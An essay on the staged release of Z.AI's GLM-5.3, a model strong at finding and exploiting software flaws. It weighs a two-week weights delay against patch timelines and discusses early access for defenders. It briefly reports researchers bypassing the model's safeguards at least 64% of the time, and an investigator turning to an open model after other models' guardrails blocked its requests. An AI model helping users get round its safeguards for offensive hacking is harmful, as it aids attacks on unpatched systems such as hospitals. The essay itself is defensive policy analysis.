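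Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 tests what a short delay can do. The company announced the model in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, it used the time to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.AI acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after it released the weights.

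The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards, since Fasano and colleagues got past them at least 64% of the time. It was more useful as a head start for defenders, who benefit fully only if:

time to find a flaw + time to fix it + time to install the fix < length of the delay

Microsoft's automatic update service doesn't force a restart until day 11, which leaves about three days to find and fix a flaw in Windows. Firefox's weekly releases leave about seven days in the worst case. At its April rate, Mozilla could fix about 200 security bugs in two weeks. Axios reports that Z.AI's models had found more than 2,400 flaws in various programs, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. Most maintainers have far fewer people than Mozilla, so many of those flaws probably needed longer.

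A delay also doesn't protect against flaws that appear after the weights are released. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to attack six versions of Firefox, all of which came out after Z.AI had published the model's weights.

Two more weeks would lengthen a lag of four to seven months by only about 7% to 12%. The extra time is still worth having for software that updates itself, but it makes almost no difference to a hospital that can update a machine just once every six months. It would help even less against biological weapons, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in two weeks. It also would not affect political posts, which small models can already write well enough.

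### Whether defenders should get access first

A developer can give defenders a longer head start by releasing a new model only to trusted defenders at first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Heim and Pilz argue that large developers should warn governments about new dangerous abilities and provide defensive tools before those abilities spread.

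Trusted access also lets models help defenders whom they might otherwise refuse, since security work often looks like an attack. Axios reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models, because the guardrails on leading US models had blocked its requests. A developer that checks who its customers are can give such an investigator more help than it gives a stranger. But the developer has to choose whom to trust, and may overlook the volunteers who maintain small but widely used programs. Z.AI partly addressed this by letting open-source maintainers have a GLM model scan their code.

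Uren thinks open models have made the argument over access pointless. The hacker who broke into 14 companies had little skill and used models that were no longer the best available. Uren believes an open model such as Qwen 3.6, running on the hacker's computer, could now do the same work. He wants governments to put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their systems, and to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as good as Mythos on their own computer.

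Uren is right about ordinary break-ins, for which attackers already have good enough models. His argument is weaker for new abilities. When he wrote in June 2026, he still thought open models couldn't run a whole campaign by themselves and mainly helped experts. GLM-5.3 later matched Mythos Preview's exploit results, about five months after Anthropic announced that model. This supports his view that restrictions don't last, but it also means defenders had those five months before attackers could download an equivalent model.

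Five months is enough time to find and fix flaws in most software that updates itself. It is too short for many industrial systems and medical devices, whose owners can't install fixes that quickly. An assessor can recommend giving defenders early access to a new model if it is much more capable than earlier ones, and spending on older systems either way.
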